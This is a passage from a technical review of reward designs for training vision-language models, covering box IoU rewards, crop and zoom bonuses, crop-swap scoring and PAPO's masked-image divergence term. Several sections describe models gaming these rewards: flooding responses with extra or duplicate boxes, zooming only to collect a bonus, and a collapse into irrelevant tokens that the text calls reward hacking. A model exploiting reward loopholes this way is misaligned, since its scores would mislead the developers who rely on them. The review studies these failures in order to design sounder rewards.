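The total reward adds this score, multiplied by 0.1, to the accuracy and format rewards, but only when the final answer is right. This condition prevents the model from earning perception reward with a short, careless solution. The small weight can still have a large effect because, when all five answers are right and correctly formatted, the rewards differ only in $R_{\text{perc}}$, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns those small differences into full-sized advantages.

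In runs on 5,000 training questions, VAPO improved on GRPO, and the type of claim made a difference:

| Training | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.0 |
| GRPO, with five claims per image as extra questions | 49.3 |
| VAPO, five claims per rollout | 51.0 |
| VAPO, 20 claims related to the question | 50.6 |
| VAPO, 20 claims written by the model itself | 51.9 |
| VAPO, 20 claims written without the question | 52.5 |

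Using the claims as extra training questions gained almost nothing, so the improvement doesn't come simply from more data. The case for emphasising late claims is weaker, since placing all 20 claims in the last 60% of the response gave 52.4, compared with 51.8 for the first 60%. Rewarding attention to the image directly averaged 51.8 in full-data runs, close to GRPO's 51.6 and far below VAPO's 56.0.

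### What each method needs

| Method | Prepared before training | Extra generation during training | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEARL | Probes and their answers | Five short responses per question | The model can report specific facts when asked |
| Vision-SR1 | Cold-start examples | A second answer for every rollout | The model can answer from the description and question |
| ViCrit | Detailed captions with planted errors | None, since this is the training task | The model can find a false phrase |
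| VAPO | True and false claims about each image | 20 yes/no answers per rollout | The model can still judge the image during its reasoning |

PEARL and Vision-SR1 can start from an ordinary set of questions and answers, although PEARL also needs a capable model to write the probes. ViCrit needs captions accurate enough that the planted error is usually the only one. VAPO needs correct labels for its claims, and when people checked 250 examples, they found that about 97% were correct.

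The methods differ on whether test questions should relate to the main problem. PEARL's do, while VAPO worked better with claims written without the question. This may be because VAPO presents its claims partway through a solution, when the model may be able to judge a related claim from what it has already written, without using the image. PEARL's probes come without any solution text, so the model can't take this shortcut. Zhang and colleagues didn't test probes written without the question, since even their larger set came from descriptions based on the question and its answer.

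## Rewarding the choice of image region

A model can also show which part of an image it is using by writing the coordinates of two opposite corners of a box around it. A program then compares this box with a labelled one. The comparison needs no judge model and isn't affected by how fluent the model's text is, but several teams found that a model can raise its score by adding extra boxes.

Developers have used bounding boxes in three ways. Some score each box against a label. Others crop the region the model chose, show the model an enlarged copy, and reward only the answer that follows. The loosest design gives a bonus for zooming in anywhere, as long as the answer is right.

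### Scoring boxes against labels

In TreeVGR, by Wang and colleagues, the model writes boxes into its reasoning as text and carries on from there, without ever seeing a crop. For a question with $M$ labelled boxes $b_k$ and a response with $N$ predicted boxes $\hat b_i$, the box reward averages two scores:

$$R_{\text{rec}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\max_i \mathrm{IoU}(\hat b_i,b_k),\qquad R_{\text{prec}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_k \mathrm{IoU}(\hat b_i,b_k),\qquad R_{\text{IoU}}=\tfrac12(R_{\text{rec}}+R_{\text{prec}})$$

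The recall term matches each labelled box with the prediction that fits it best, and the precision term matches each prediction with the labelled box that fits it best. The resulting reward is worth up to 1, the same as the accuracy and format rewards.

Suppose a question has one labelled box, and the model draws it perfectly but adds nine boxes on empty background. Recall is still 1.0, but precision falls to 0.1, so their average is 0.55. If the reward were recall alone, extra boxes would never lower it, and any of them might raise it by matching a labelled box.

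Without the precision term, TreeVGR's model listed more and more boxes, never reached an answer, and scored zero on all three benchmarks in the experiment. Choosing a model by mean IoU alone would still have favored this one, because its boxes reached 78.3% on TreeBench, a set of 405 questions about small objects in crowded photographs, while the full method reached 44.0%.

Averaging recall and precision can still reward hedging. If ten objects look equally likely to be the target, boxing one at random earns 0.1 on average, while boxing all ten earns 0.55 every time. The precision term was enough to stop the model from producing too many boxes in TreeVGR's runs, but developers whose targets are harder to identify should track the number of boxes per response.

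### Pairing the boxes off

TreeVGR's precision term also misses duplicates. Five nearly identical boxes on one target all fit it well, so precision stays near 1. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *An LMM for Precisely Grounding Elements in Documents*, raise this objection and use one-to-one matching instead. Their model, PreciseDoc-Reasoner, answers questions about documents and boxes the passages it relies on. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, pairs predicted boxes with labelled ones so that the total IoU is as high as possible and no box appears in two pairs. If $A$ is the set of pairs on a page, the page's score is

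$$R_{\text{page}}=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{(i,j)\in A}\mathbf 1[\mathrm{IoU}(\hat b_i,b_j)>0.5]-\frac{|N-M|}{N}$$

The first part is the share of pairs that overlap well enough, and the second penalises a wrong number of boxes. The rewards compare as follows when there is one labelled box:

| Predicted boxes | Recall term alone | TreeVGR | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exact box | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
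| One exact box and nine empty ones | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Five copies of the exact box | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| One box with an IoU of 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| One box with an IoU of 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 |

Boxing all ten candidates now earns 0.1, exactly what a random pick earns on average, so it no longer pays.

Pairing alone doesn't achieve this, because unpaired boxes drop out of the first part of the formula. When Lu and colleagues kept the pairing but removed the penalty, the model again produced large numbers of similar boxes, sometimes without a final answer. Its answer accuracy on BBox-DocVQA, a document benchmark, was 34.6% without the penalty and 76.0% with it. Mean IoU on the same benchmark was higher without the penalty (72.0% against 51.2%), because there it only measures whether the model found the labelled boxes. On TRIG, where mean IoU compares the combined area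 of the predicted boxes with the combined labelled area, it was 10.5% without the penalty and 46.4% with it.

As written, the penalty divides by the number of predicted boxes, so surplus boxes always subtract less than one point, while a response that finds only one of five labelled boxes loses four. Lu and colleagues give the reward's range as 0 to 1, so their code presumably sets negative rewards to zero. Dividing by the larger of the predicted and labelled counts would treat surplus and missing boxes alike.

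*SpatialCORE* (Sultan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also pairs boxes, for questions about the relative positions of objects. It deducts 0.3 for each unpaired box. Its pair score also compares the boxes' names, so a box drawn around a traffic light gets less credit if it is named "traffic sign". The name contributes up to a fifth of the score, so a model can earn a small reward for naming the right object even if the box is in the wrong place.

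### Continuous scores and thresholds

TreeVGR rewards every increase in overlap, while Lu and colleagues give a reward only when the IoU exceeds 0.5. Suppose four rollouts all answer correctly and differ only in their boxes, which have IoUs of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. A continuous reward gives them advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. A threshold of 0.5 gives all four the same reward, so their advantages are zero and the model doesn't learn to prefer the best box.

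Now suppose the IoUs are 0.80, 0.82, 0.84 and 0.86. After GRPO's rescaling, the continuous reward produces the same four advantages as before, even though the boxes now differ by only a few pixels, while the threshold reward is the same for all four. A continuous score is therefore more useful while the model is still learning to find things, and a threshold makes more sense once it can. SpatialCORE compromises by subtracting a margin from the IoU and setting negative results to zero, so weak overlaps earn no reward but the others are still graded.

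Thresholds are also much stricter for small targets. A box of the right size that is shifted sideways by a third of its width has an IoU of 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 therefore allows a sideways error of 100 pixels for a target 300 pixels wide, but only four pixels for a label 12 pixels wide.

IoU may be the wrong measure if the model will be shown an enlarged crop. A crop twice as wide and twice as tall as its target can contain the whole target and still have an IoU of only 0.25. Helm and Gurevych (2026), in *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum*, compared measures of crop quality on synthetic grids of muffins and chihuahuas, which look alike from a distance. Recall, which for a single crop is the share of the target inside it, tracked final accuracy most closely. A reward for crops could therefore be based on recall, with a limit on crop size because the whole image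 covers every target.

### How much the box reward adds

TreeVGR's experiments separate the box reward from the rest of the training. MME-RealWorld-Lite tests models on detailed real-world images.

| Version | TreeBench accuracy | TreeBench mean IoU | V* | MME-RealWorld-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 37.0 | – | 71.2 | 42.3 |
| After the cold start | 39.0 | 23.4 | 76.4 | 48.4 |
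| After RL, no box reward | 38.0 | 27.2 | 87.9 | 51.6 |
| After RL, precision term only | 45.4 | 20.6 | 89.5 | 52.6 |
| After RL, both terms | 50.4 | 44.0 | 91.1 | 54.9 |
| RL without cold start or boxes | 39.0 | – | 86.9 | 46.3 |

The box reward adds 12.4 points on TreeBench (about 50 questions), 3.3 on MME-RealWorld-Lite, and 3.2 on V* (six questions). Training without boxes raises V* from 71.2 to 86.9. Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the training data, much of which comes from V*'s own training set. A high V* score from a model trained on those questions is therefore weak evidence that the box reward helps.

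Wang and colleagues argue that better localisation produces better answers. The precision-only run complicates that account, because its accuracy on TreeBench is 7.4 points higher than without a box reward, though its mean IoU is lower. The model may have boxed one relevant object well and left out the others, which sharply lowers this measure of IoU. It evidently didn't need to box every relevant object for its answers to improve. Across individual questions, wrong answers tended to come with poorer boxes when the task was to identify something, but the link was weaker when the model had to reason about perspective or order.

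Another experiment estimates how much perfect boxes help. When the prompt included the correct coordinates, the untrained 7B model's TreeBench score rose by 6.7 points, from 37.0 to 43.7, and Gemini-2.5-Pro's rose from 54.1 to 61.0. TreeVGR, whose boxes were often wrong, scored 13.4 points above the untrained model's original 37.0. An untrained model may use coordinates poorly, so perfect boxes could add more than 6.7 points for a trained one, but the comparison suggests that training improved more than just the choice of region.

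SpatialCORE's gains are smaller. On the 1,533 test questions of OmniSpatial, a spatial reasoning benchmark, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking scored 43.9 without further training, 45.9 after GRPO and 48.5 with SpatialCORE. On SpatiaLab, which supplied no training data, the corresponding scores were 44.8, 46.2 and 47.9.

Its labels were inexpensive to make because no person drew them. GPT-4o-mini picked out the objects mentioned in each question and its options, and the detector Grounding DINO drew boxes around them. Sultan and colleagues checked 262 of these boxes by hand and found 251 correct. The detector had given all 11 incorrect boxes a confidence below 0.70, which supports their decision to give such boxes less weight. Coverage is a bigger limitation, since only 71% of the 5,643 training questions about objects that a box could mark received at least one usable box.

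To test how much label quality matters, they corrupted 40% of the boxes by deleting them, moving them or swapping their names. The model still scored 46.7, which they emphasise is 2.8 points above the untrained model. However, its advantage over ordinary GRPO fell from 2.5 points to 0.8.

### Rewarding confident boxes

SpatialCORE also pays more for boxes that the model draws with confidence. A model writes coordinates digit by digit, and the spread of its probabilities at each digit shows how unsure it is. If $H$ is this uncertainty, scaled from 0 to 1 and averaged over a box's coordinates, the box's pair score is multiplied by

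$$\omega=0.1+0.9\,(1-H)$$

A box with a pair score of 0.8 contributes 0.66 when the uncertainty is 0.2, but only 0.15 when it is 0.9. The risk is that a model could raise its reward by becoming more certain of the same mediocre boxes.

That doesn't seem to have happened here. Before training, boxes with lower uncertainty tended to be worse, with a correlation of +0.38 between uncertainty and IoU. After training, the correlation was −0.42. The quarter of boxes with the lowest uncertainty had a mean IoU of 77%, and the quarter with the highest had 36%, measured against the detector's labels. Removing the confidence weight lowered accuracy from 56.3% to 52.3% on one part of OmniSpatial. These percentages are consistent with a set of 300 questions, in which case the difference would be 12 answers.

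### When the boxes disappear

Besides flooding, a box reward can fail because the model stops drawing boxes. Sultan and colleagues trained their base model for a full pass through the data without a cold start. The grounding reward never rose above 0.003 and ended at 0.000, by which time the model had stopped producing boxes. It still reasoned and answered in the normal format, so a developer who logged only accuracy and format would have missed the failure.

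A cold start on 1,000 examples prevented this. The model then drew boxes in 95% to 100% of its training responses, and the grounding reward stayed between 0.15 and 0.33.

GRPO's group comparison helps explain why the boxes don't come back on their own. SpatialCORE deducts up to 0.3 when a response contains no box although a label exists. But if all four rollouts for a question leave out the boxes, all four lose the same amount, so the deduction has no effect on their advantages. (The final reward of zero is hard to square with that deduction, which should leave a model without boxes below zero.)

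TreeVGR's cold start is much larger, at 35,000 examples, each with several boxes. In 4,700 of them, Wang and colleagues inserted a random wrong box followed by a remark that it seems to be wrong, to teach the model to correct itself. Their early attempts without a cold start were slow because the model took many steps to find relevant regions.

### Working out what to box

Sometimes a model fails to locate an object because it hasn't worked out which object the question means. *DVGBench* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 2,863 examples from drone images. Each target has an explicit description, based on features like colour and position, and an implicit one that takes some knowledge to resolve, such as "the vehicle making an illegal left turn".

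Their model, DroneVG-R1, receives the implicit description, rewrites it as an explicit one and then draws a single box. It receives one reward if the box's IoU exceeds 0.5 and another if the box's coordinates are within 10 pixels of the label's. A reasoning reward is 1 if the rewritten description has a high Jaccard similarity to the human one. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words the two descriptions share divided by the number of distinct words across both.

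Zhou and colleagues report that this reasoning reward mattered more than the box reward. The 7B model's accuracy on implicit descriptions rose from 43.8% to 52.1% overall, compared with 50.3% for supervised training. Its accuracy rose from 34.4% to 45.7% when success required correct boxes for both descriptions of the same object.

The result is surprising because the reasoning reward can only rarely be given. The similarity has to exceed 0.9, so if the human description has ten or fewer different words, a single missing word loses the reward. Anyone reusing this reward should log how often it is given and probably lower the threshold. The finding also comes from a task in which the box is the final answer, so it doesn't show that box rewards are unimportant when boxes are an intermediate step towards another answer. It suggests that when a model boxes the wrong thing, it is worth checking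 whether its reasoning identified the right target.

### Letting the answer judge the crop

Labelled boxes are expensive to collect, and the best region for answering a question may not be the one an annotator would choose. *Ground-R1* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does not score the box's position. The model first writes some reasoning and a box, for which it receives only a format reward. A program then crops and enlarges that region, and the model answers using both the full image and the crop.

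For each question, Ground-R1 samples four boxes and then two answers from each crop, which makes eight responses in one GRPO group. Suppose a question asks for the price on a small tag, and three of the eight answers are right:

| Crop | Its two answers | Their advantages | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole price tag | Right, right | +1.29, +1.29 | +2.58 |
| Half of the tag | Right, wrong | +1.29, −0.77 | +0.52 |
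| Shop window | Wrong, wrong | −0.77, −0.77 | −1.55 |
| Pavement | Wrong, wrong | −0.77, −0.77 | −1.55 |

If the update includes the tokens that specify each box, as joint training requires, the model learns to crop the whole tag without anyone labelling it. But two answers give only a rough estimate of a crop's value, and the model can still read the full image. If it can answer correctly 70% of the time without a useful crop, both answers will be right about half the time even when the crop shows only pavement.

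Cao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 8,000 questions from VisCoT, a dataset that comes with labelled regions, and discarded the labels. They compared Ground-R1 with ordinary answer-only training and with a version that also rewards IoU:

| Training | VisCoT | MME-RealWorld-Lite | MM-Vet | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer rewards, no crop | 78.0 | 35.1 | 53.2 | 88.4 |
| Answer rewards, with crop | 81.7 | 46.2 | 69.8 | 89.5 |
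| Answer and box rewards, with crop | 82.0 | 46.8 | 70.2 | 88.6 |

The crop helps on all four benchmarks. The difference on MM-Vet is 16.6 points, mostly because training without crops lowered the untrained model's score from 67.1 to 53.2. Once the model has crops, the labels add almost nothing to its scores. The overlap between its boxes and the labels also increased steadily during training, though no reward depended on it.

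In the same experiments, supervised training on labelled boxes followed by answers gave 69.9 on VisCoT, lower than the 74.5 from supervised training on answers alone. Cao and colleagues suspect that the model memorised coordinates from the training images.

Box labels raised the score on MME-RealWorld-Lite by 0.6 points in Ground-R1 and by 3.3 in TreeVGR. A difference in design may explain the gap. In Ground-R1, a bad box produces a useless crop, which makes a wrong answer more likely, so the answer reward already partly reflects the quality of the box. TreeVGR's model never sees a crop, so it can answer correctly even when the box coordinates in its text are wrong. If this explanation is right, labels matter most when the box has little effect on what the model sees next. But the two papers used different training data and reported different scores for the same untrained model on this benchmark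 (33.8 and 42.3), so a proper test would add and remove crops and labels within one setup.

*GRIT* (2025) also uses no box labels or worked reasoning examples, and it needs little data. It uses a variant of GRPO to train the model to mix box coordinates into its written reasoning. Without labels, the training can't directly compare those coordinates with the correct region, so a developer should check a sample of the boxes against the objects they are supposed to mark.

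### Paying a bonus for zooming in

A model may never learn to use a zoom tool from answer rewards. Helm and Gurevych found that the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 72.3 on V* without the tool and 15.7 with it. Early in training, responses that zoom therefore mostly fail, so GRPO gives them negative advantages and the model learns to stop zooming before it learns to zoom well. In *DeepEyes* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the model avoided the tool at first and chose poor regions when it did use it.

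They added a conditional bonus. For a response $\tau$, the reward is

$$R(\tau)=R_{\text{acc}}(\tau)+R_{\text{format}}(\tau)+\mathbf 1[R_{\text{acc}}(\tau)>0]\,R_{\text{tool}}(\tau)$$

The model receives $R_{\text{tool}}$ only if it zooms at least once and answers correctly. The bonus does not depend on which region it crops, so the model receives as much for cropping empty sky as for cropping the object in question, provided it answers correctly from the full image.

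GRPO's rescaling can give even a small bonus a strong effect, as with VAPO's small perception reward. If every rollout in a group is correct and half of them zoomed, those that zoomed get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, whatever the bonus's size. The model then learns to zoom even on questions it can already answer without zooming. Zheng and colleagues report that their model went through a stage of frequent zooming and later became more selective.

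DeepEyes also removed training questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B always or never got right, and it kept questions about fine detail only if the correct region made them solvable. It therefore uses region labels to select data, although its reward doesn't need them.

After training, DeepEyes scored 90.1 on V*, up from 71.2, and gained 6 to 7 points on HR-Bench, another test with very large images. TreeVGR's run without boxes reached 86.9 on V* after training largely on questions from the same source, so zooming may account for little of DeepEyes's improvement on V*. DeepEyes gained only 0.6 to 1.0 points on the three RefCOCO benchmarks, which test locating objects from descriptions. On TreeBench, Wang and colleagues measured it at 37.5, half a point above the untrained model.

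Released models have been trained with this kind of reward too. According to Helm and Gurevych, Alibaba's team had a larger model estimate how many tool calls each question needed, then rewarded Qwen3-VL for making about that many. Like the DeepEyes bonus, this reward depends on the model's tool use, not on which image region it selects.

### Swapping the crop

An accurate box followed by a right answer doesn't prove that the model used the region. It might have answered from the rest of the image or from common sense. Wang and colleagues found cases in which TreeVGR's box was accurate but text-based knowledge seemed to override the visual evidence inside it. Answers can also be right when the boxes are poor. On BBox-DocVQA, Lu and colleagues measured GPT-5.2 at 91.9% answer accuracy with a mean IoU of 2.2%.

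Hiding the labelled objects shows whether the questions require them. When Wang and colleagues did this on TreeBench, OpenAI o3's score fell from 54.8 to 33.8 and Gemini-2.5-Pro's from 54.1 to 33.1. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score fell only from 37.0 to 31.8, which suggests that it got many of its answers right without using those objects. Because the test hides regions marked by an annotator, it doesn't show whether the model relied on the region it chose, which a developer also needs to know.

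Helm and Gurevych built that test into a reward. When a response zooms in and answers correctly, they treat its crop as a good one and generate a wrong crop nearby. They then keep the text $M$ that the model wrote after zooming and compute how probable each of its tokens would have been after either crop. With $P$ for the probability after the real crop and $P'$ for the probability after the swapped one, each token contributes

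$$\tilde r=\ln\frac{2P}{P+P'}$$

Suppose the model zooms in on a car and writes "red". If that word has a probability of 0.8 after the real crop and 0.2 after the swapped one, it contributes +0.47. If both probabilities are 0.5, it contributes nothing, and if they are 0.2 and 0.8, it contributes −0.92. Helm and Gurevych limit each token's contribution, add the contributions up and compress the total to between −1 and 1. A correct answer receives its normal reward plus a multiple of this total. An irrelevant crop that leaves the text equally probable receives no bonus, whereas DeepEyes would give it the full bonus.

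The swapped crop starts far from the real one and overlaps it more as training progresses, so the model has to choose its region increasingly precisely. The method needs no region labels or cold start, and it adds modest computation because the model only rescores existing text.

Helm and Gurevych compared it with the DeepEyes bonus in the same setup, averaging over V*, two versions of HR-Bench and MME-RealWorld:

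| Training | Tested without zoom | Tested with zoom | With zoom, after further ordinary RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No zoom tool | 72.6 | – | – |
| Bonus for zooming, as in DeepEyes | 73.5 | 74.8 | 75.9 |
| Crop-swap reward | 73.7 | 75.4 | 77.1 |

A model trained with the DeepEyes bonus and tested with the tool scores 2.3 points higher than one trained without a tool. With the crop-swap reward, the score is another 0.6 points higher, or 1.2 after further training. On V*, the crop-swap model answers only two more questions correctly than the bonus model at each stage. The comparison therefore only slightly favours checking the crop's effect.

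Because the reward adds up all the text written after the zoom, a model can earn it by describing the crop, as in "the enlarged image shows a red car", even if it would have given the same final answer without zooming. Computing the score for the answer tokens alone would separate the crop's effect on the answer from its effect on the description. The swap can also be used to evaluate any model that crops. A developer can replace the chosen region with another of the same size, let the model write a new answer, and compare accuracy with the original crop, the swapped crop and no crop. If the three scores are about the same, the model isn't using the regions it selects, even if its boxes match the labels well.

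## Rewarding responses that depend on the image

Helm and Gurevych's crop swap tests whether a response depends on the chosen crop. PAPO (perception-aware policy optimization), by Wang and colleagues, tests whether the response depends on the image as a whole, without using boxes, fact lists or a judge model. If hiding much of the image hardly changes a response's probability, the model could have written that response without seeing most of the image.

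### PAPO step by step

The model first samples five responses to a question with the full image, as in ordinary GRPO. A program then divides the image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and blackens each one with a probability of 0.6. The model then computes the probability of each token in the same five responses, given the question, the masked image and the preceding tokens.

PAPO adds three terms to $J_{i,t}$, GRPO's objective for one token, which already includes the penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for drifting from the reference model:

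$$J^{\mathrm{PAPO}}_{i,t}=J_{i,t}+\gamma D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta\|\pi_\theta^{\mathrm{mask}}]-\eta_1\mathcal H[\pi_\theta]-\eta_2\mathcal H[\pi_\theta^{\mathrm{mask}}]$$

$\pi_\theta^{\mathrm{mask}}$ is the same model with the same weights, given the masked image. The $\gamma$ term is the divergence that training increases. $\mathcal H$ is entropy, which is zero when the model is certain of the next token and grows as its predictions spread out. Wang and colleagues call the last two terms the double entropy loss and use them to keep training from collapsing. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they set $\beta$ to 0.01, $\gamma$ to 0.02 and both entropy weights to 0.05. For the 3B model, they kept the same $\beta$ and $\gamma$ but left out the entropy terms.

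### Checking the formula

PAPO estimates the divergence from the tokens the model wrote. If $r$ is a token's probability with the full image divided by its probability with the masked one, the estimate is $r-\ln r-1$. A token that is twice as probable with the full image has $r=2$ and scores 0.31, while one that is equally probable either way scores 0. A token that is half as probable with the full image scores 0.19, so the score is positive even when the image makes the token less likely.

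Used as a reward, this would encourage the model to write words that the image makes less probable. PAPO instead uses it as a term in the objective, so the update moves $r$ further from 1 in whichever direction it already lies. At $r=0.5$, the update makes the word even less probable when the image is visible. This helps if the word is false, but does harm if the word is true and the model has misread the image.

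The ratio also appears to be upside down. *From Estimation to Optimization*, a post on KL penalties in language-model training, sets out the standard version, which John Schulman described. To estimate the divergence of $q$ from $p$ using samples from $q$, the ratio should be $p/q$. PAPO samples its responses with the full image, so the masked probability belongs on top. That changes the estimate as follows:

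| Full-image probability ÷ masked probability | As printed | Standard estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 6.70 | 1.40 |

The difference is small for modest ratios and very large for extreme ones. Suppose "25" has a probability of 0.8 with the full image and 0.001 with the masked one, as in the earlier KL example. The standard estimator averages the true divergence, about 5.0, while the printed formula averages about 634. If the code follows the printed formula, it gives the model a much stronger incentive to widen gaps that are already large. Correcting the ratio may not be enough, because *From Estimation to Optimization* also explains that the best estimator of a KL divergence is not necessarily the best loss.

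The paper writes $r$ as a ratio for the whole response, although the objective averages over tokens. A whole-response ratio would be unusable because small differences per token multiply. If each of 200 tokens were 10% more probable with the image, the ratio would be about 190 million.

The entropy terms have a similar problem. Wang and colleagues subtract entropy from an objective that training maximises, which should keep entropy low, as they intend. But they say they compute $\mathcal H$ as the log-probability of the response, when an entropy estimate should be the negative of that. Without the minus sign, the terms favour improbable words and raise entropy.

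Even with the minus sign, the second term would not measure the entropy of the masked predictions. The tokens come from the model with the full image, so the average of $-\ln\pi_\theta^{\mathrm{mask}}$ equals $\mathcal H[\pi_\theta]$ plus the divergence that PAPO tries to increase. Penalising that sum with a weight of 0.05 while rewarding the divergence with a weight of 0.02 would, on balance, make the full-image and masked predictions more similar.

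The released code may avoid this conflict by accident. According to the *PAPO* code repository (MikeWangWZHL, 2025), the program doesn't recompute the masked probabilities for the entropy loss by default. Stored probabilities have no gradient, so the second entropy term would have no effect on the update. The repository still reports a slight improvement over a single entropy term, which may just be variation between runs. Its overview describes the perception term only as a KL divergence to maximise, so a developer should check the ratio and both signs in the loss function before training.

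Copying another implementation won't resolve these questions. Hugging Face's *PAPO Trainer*, part of a widely used training library, describes the second entropy term as encouraging uncertain predictions on masked images, which is the opposite of the paper's aim. By default, it hides 30% of the image, gives the perception term a weight of 0.1 and applies no penalty for drifting from the reference model. In Wang and colleagues' runs, a weight of 0.04 ruined a model. The two programs may scale the term differently, but the paper's values are a safer starting point.

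### How much of the image to hide

Wang and colleagues found that masking random patches of the image worked better than masking the most salient ones. They identified salient patches using the attention of DINOv2, a vision model that tends to focus on prominent objects. They suggest that masking salient patches removes whole objects, while random masking leaves fragments of most things visible.

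The mask's geometry fits that explanation. Qwen2.5-VL merges each 2-by-2 block of patches into one visual token. If the mask lines up with those patches, only 13% of visual tokens lose all four of theirs, and most lose some detail. In a follow-up, Wang and colleagues examined 90 questions that only the random-masking model got right, and found that the other model had mostly made perception errors. But most errors under plain GRPO were also perception errors, so we can't learn much about masking from this pattern.

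For the 3B model, hiding 60% of patches raised scores on vision-dependent benchmarks by 4.5% relative to GRPO. The gain was 2.7% with 80% hidden and 2.3% with either 40% or all patches hidden. Hiding every patch, which leaves a black image, also made training collapse sooner. A model can tell a black image from a real one without interpreting what the real one shows, so it can increase the divergence just by reacting to the presence of a picture.

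### How strongly to weight the term

The weight has a narrow useful range. These are averages for the 3B model, with MathVerse counted once in full and once for its most visual questions:

| Weight $\gamma$ | Five general scores | Four vision-dependent scores | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (GRPO) | 51.9 | 43.0 | 47.9 |
| 0.005 | 52.4 | 43.7 | 48.6 |
| 0.01 | 52.5 | 45.2 | 49.3 |
| 0.02 | 53.4 | 45.6 | 49.9 |
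| 0.04 | 31.2 | 38.3 | 34.4 |

The best weight in the table is 0.02. At 0.04 the model collapsed, even with the double entropy loss. Larger models collapse at lower weights, and the 7B model did so at 0.02 unless Wang and colleagues added some form of regularisation. For training without the penalty for drifting from the reference model, they recommend a weight of 0.01 together with the double entropy loss, because 0.02 led to collapse even with that loss.

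### What collapse looks like

A collapsed model starts on the problem and then fills its reasoning with unrelated words and numbers. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini score how relevant responses were to their questions, and the collapsed 7B model scored about 18% lower than the GRPO model. The divergence between its full-image and masked-image predictions also varied 8.4 times as much from token to token.

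This is a form of reward hacking. The reward for an answer is at most 1, but the divergence has no upper limit. The model can increase it just by writing tokens whose probabilities change sharply when patches are removed, without reading the image any better.

As collapse begins, the perception loss drops sharply. This loss is the negative of the divergence, so the divergence is presumably rising sharply. The training reward falls, a growing share of tokens hits the upper clipping limit, and entropy rises for both the full-image and the masked predictions.

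The rise in entropy led Wang and colleagues to try three entropy penalties alongside a stronger KL penalty. They tested all four on the 7B run that had collapsed:

| Remedy | Effect | Average of nine scores |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger penalty for drifting from the reference model | Prevented collapse | 60.4 |
| Entropy penalty on full-image predictions | Prevented collapse | 61.1 |
| Entropy penalty on masked predictions | Delayed collapse | – |
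| Both entropy penalties | Prevented collapse | 61.7 |

Plain GRPO averaged 58.8. The penalty on full-image predictions seems to matter most for preventing collapse, since it worked alone and the penalty on masked-image predictions did not. With both entropy weights at 0.01, the model collapsed late in training, but it stayed stable with weights of 0.03 and 0.05.

The run that collapsed at 0.01 still averaged 59.4, above GRPO, and scored 92.5 on a counting benchmark, higher than any stable run. A developer who looked only at the final average could mistake the run for a success.

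### How much of the gain comes from the perception term

Counting also accounts for much of PAPO's gain with the 7B model. The counting score rose from 73.9 to 89.8, while the other eight scores rose by an average of 1.3 points. On OCRBench v2, which tests reading text in images, PAPO beat GRPO by 0.9 points with both the 3B and 7B models.

Removing the reference penalty from GRPO is a useful control, because PAPO pushes the model away from where it started and so does removing that penalty. Without the penalty or a perception term, the 7B model averaged 61.3. Adding PAPO's terms to that run gave 61.5. For the 3B model, the same change raised the average from 50.2 to 53.2. The perception term therefore has a clear benefit at 3B, but at 7B a developer could get nearly all of the improvement by deleting a penalty. (PAPO's largest reported gain, 17.5%, is over a DAPO run that had collapsed.)

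### Why dependence is not accuracy

A response can depend on the image even when the model has misread it. The table applies PAPO's printed formula to invented probabilities for four statements in the circle problem, where OA and OB are radii and angle BOC is given as 50° in the question.

| Statement | True? | Probability with image | Probability with mask | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OA and OB are radii" | Yes | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.31 |
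| "OA and AC are radii" | No | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.61 |
| "Angle BOC is 50°" | Yes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| "AB is a diameter" | No | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.19 |

The misreading scores five times as much as the correct reading, and the true statement taken from the question scores zero. Using the standard form of the ratio would shrink the gap but keep the order of the first two rows.

PAPO relies on the answer reward to favour accurate readings. This works when a group contains both right and wrong answers and the right ones tend to come from reading the diagram correctly. When all five answers are wrong, the answer reward has no effect, but PAPO's term still makes the misreading more probable. A developer could limit this by applying the term only to responses with right answers, although it would still reinforce misreadings that happen to produce right answers.

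A measure based on correct answers can still lower accuracy. In *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, Xu (2026) penalised correct answers that stayed the same when the video's frames were shuffled. The model relied less on the shortcut of ignoring frame order, but its accuracy also fell.

Wang and colleagues' best evidence that PAPO improves perception is a manual audit in which it made 30.5% fewer perception errors than GRPO. A drop that large suggests that greater dependence on the image did usually come with more accurate reading of it. However, the audit started from wrong GRPO responses, and the models' answers vary somewhat between attempts. If Wang and colleagues judged PAPO on the same questions, some errors would have disappeared on any second attempt, and running GRPO again would show how many.

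Of 60 questions on which GRPO had made a perception error, PAPO answered 41% correctly, made another perception error on 24% and made a different kind of error on 25%, so fixing a misreading often isn't enough to fix the answer. The sample contains only GRPO's failures, so it can't show how often PAPO misread images that GRPO had read correctly.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether PAPO makes a model rely on images indiscriminately, by pairing questions from MMLU-Pro, a text-only exam, with pictures of random noise. The 3B model scored 40.7 with PAPO and 39.3 with GRPO, and the 7B model scored 50.6 and 50.8. PAPO evidently didn't make the models more susceptible to irrelevant images. But random noise contains nothing to misread, so the result doesn't show whether the models read images accurately. Ye and colleagues' image pairs, which differ in one fact and so require different answers,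 would test that directly.

### The mutual-information argument

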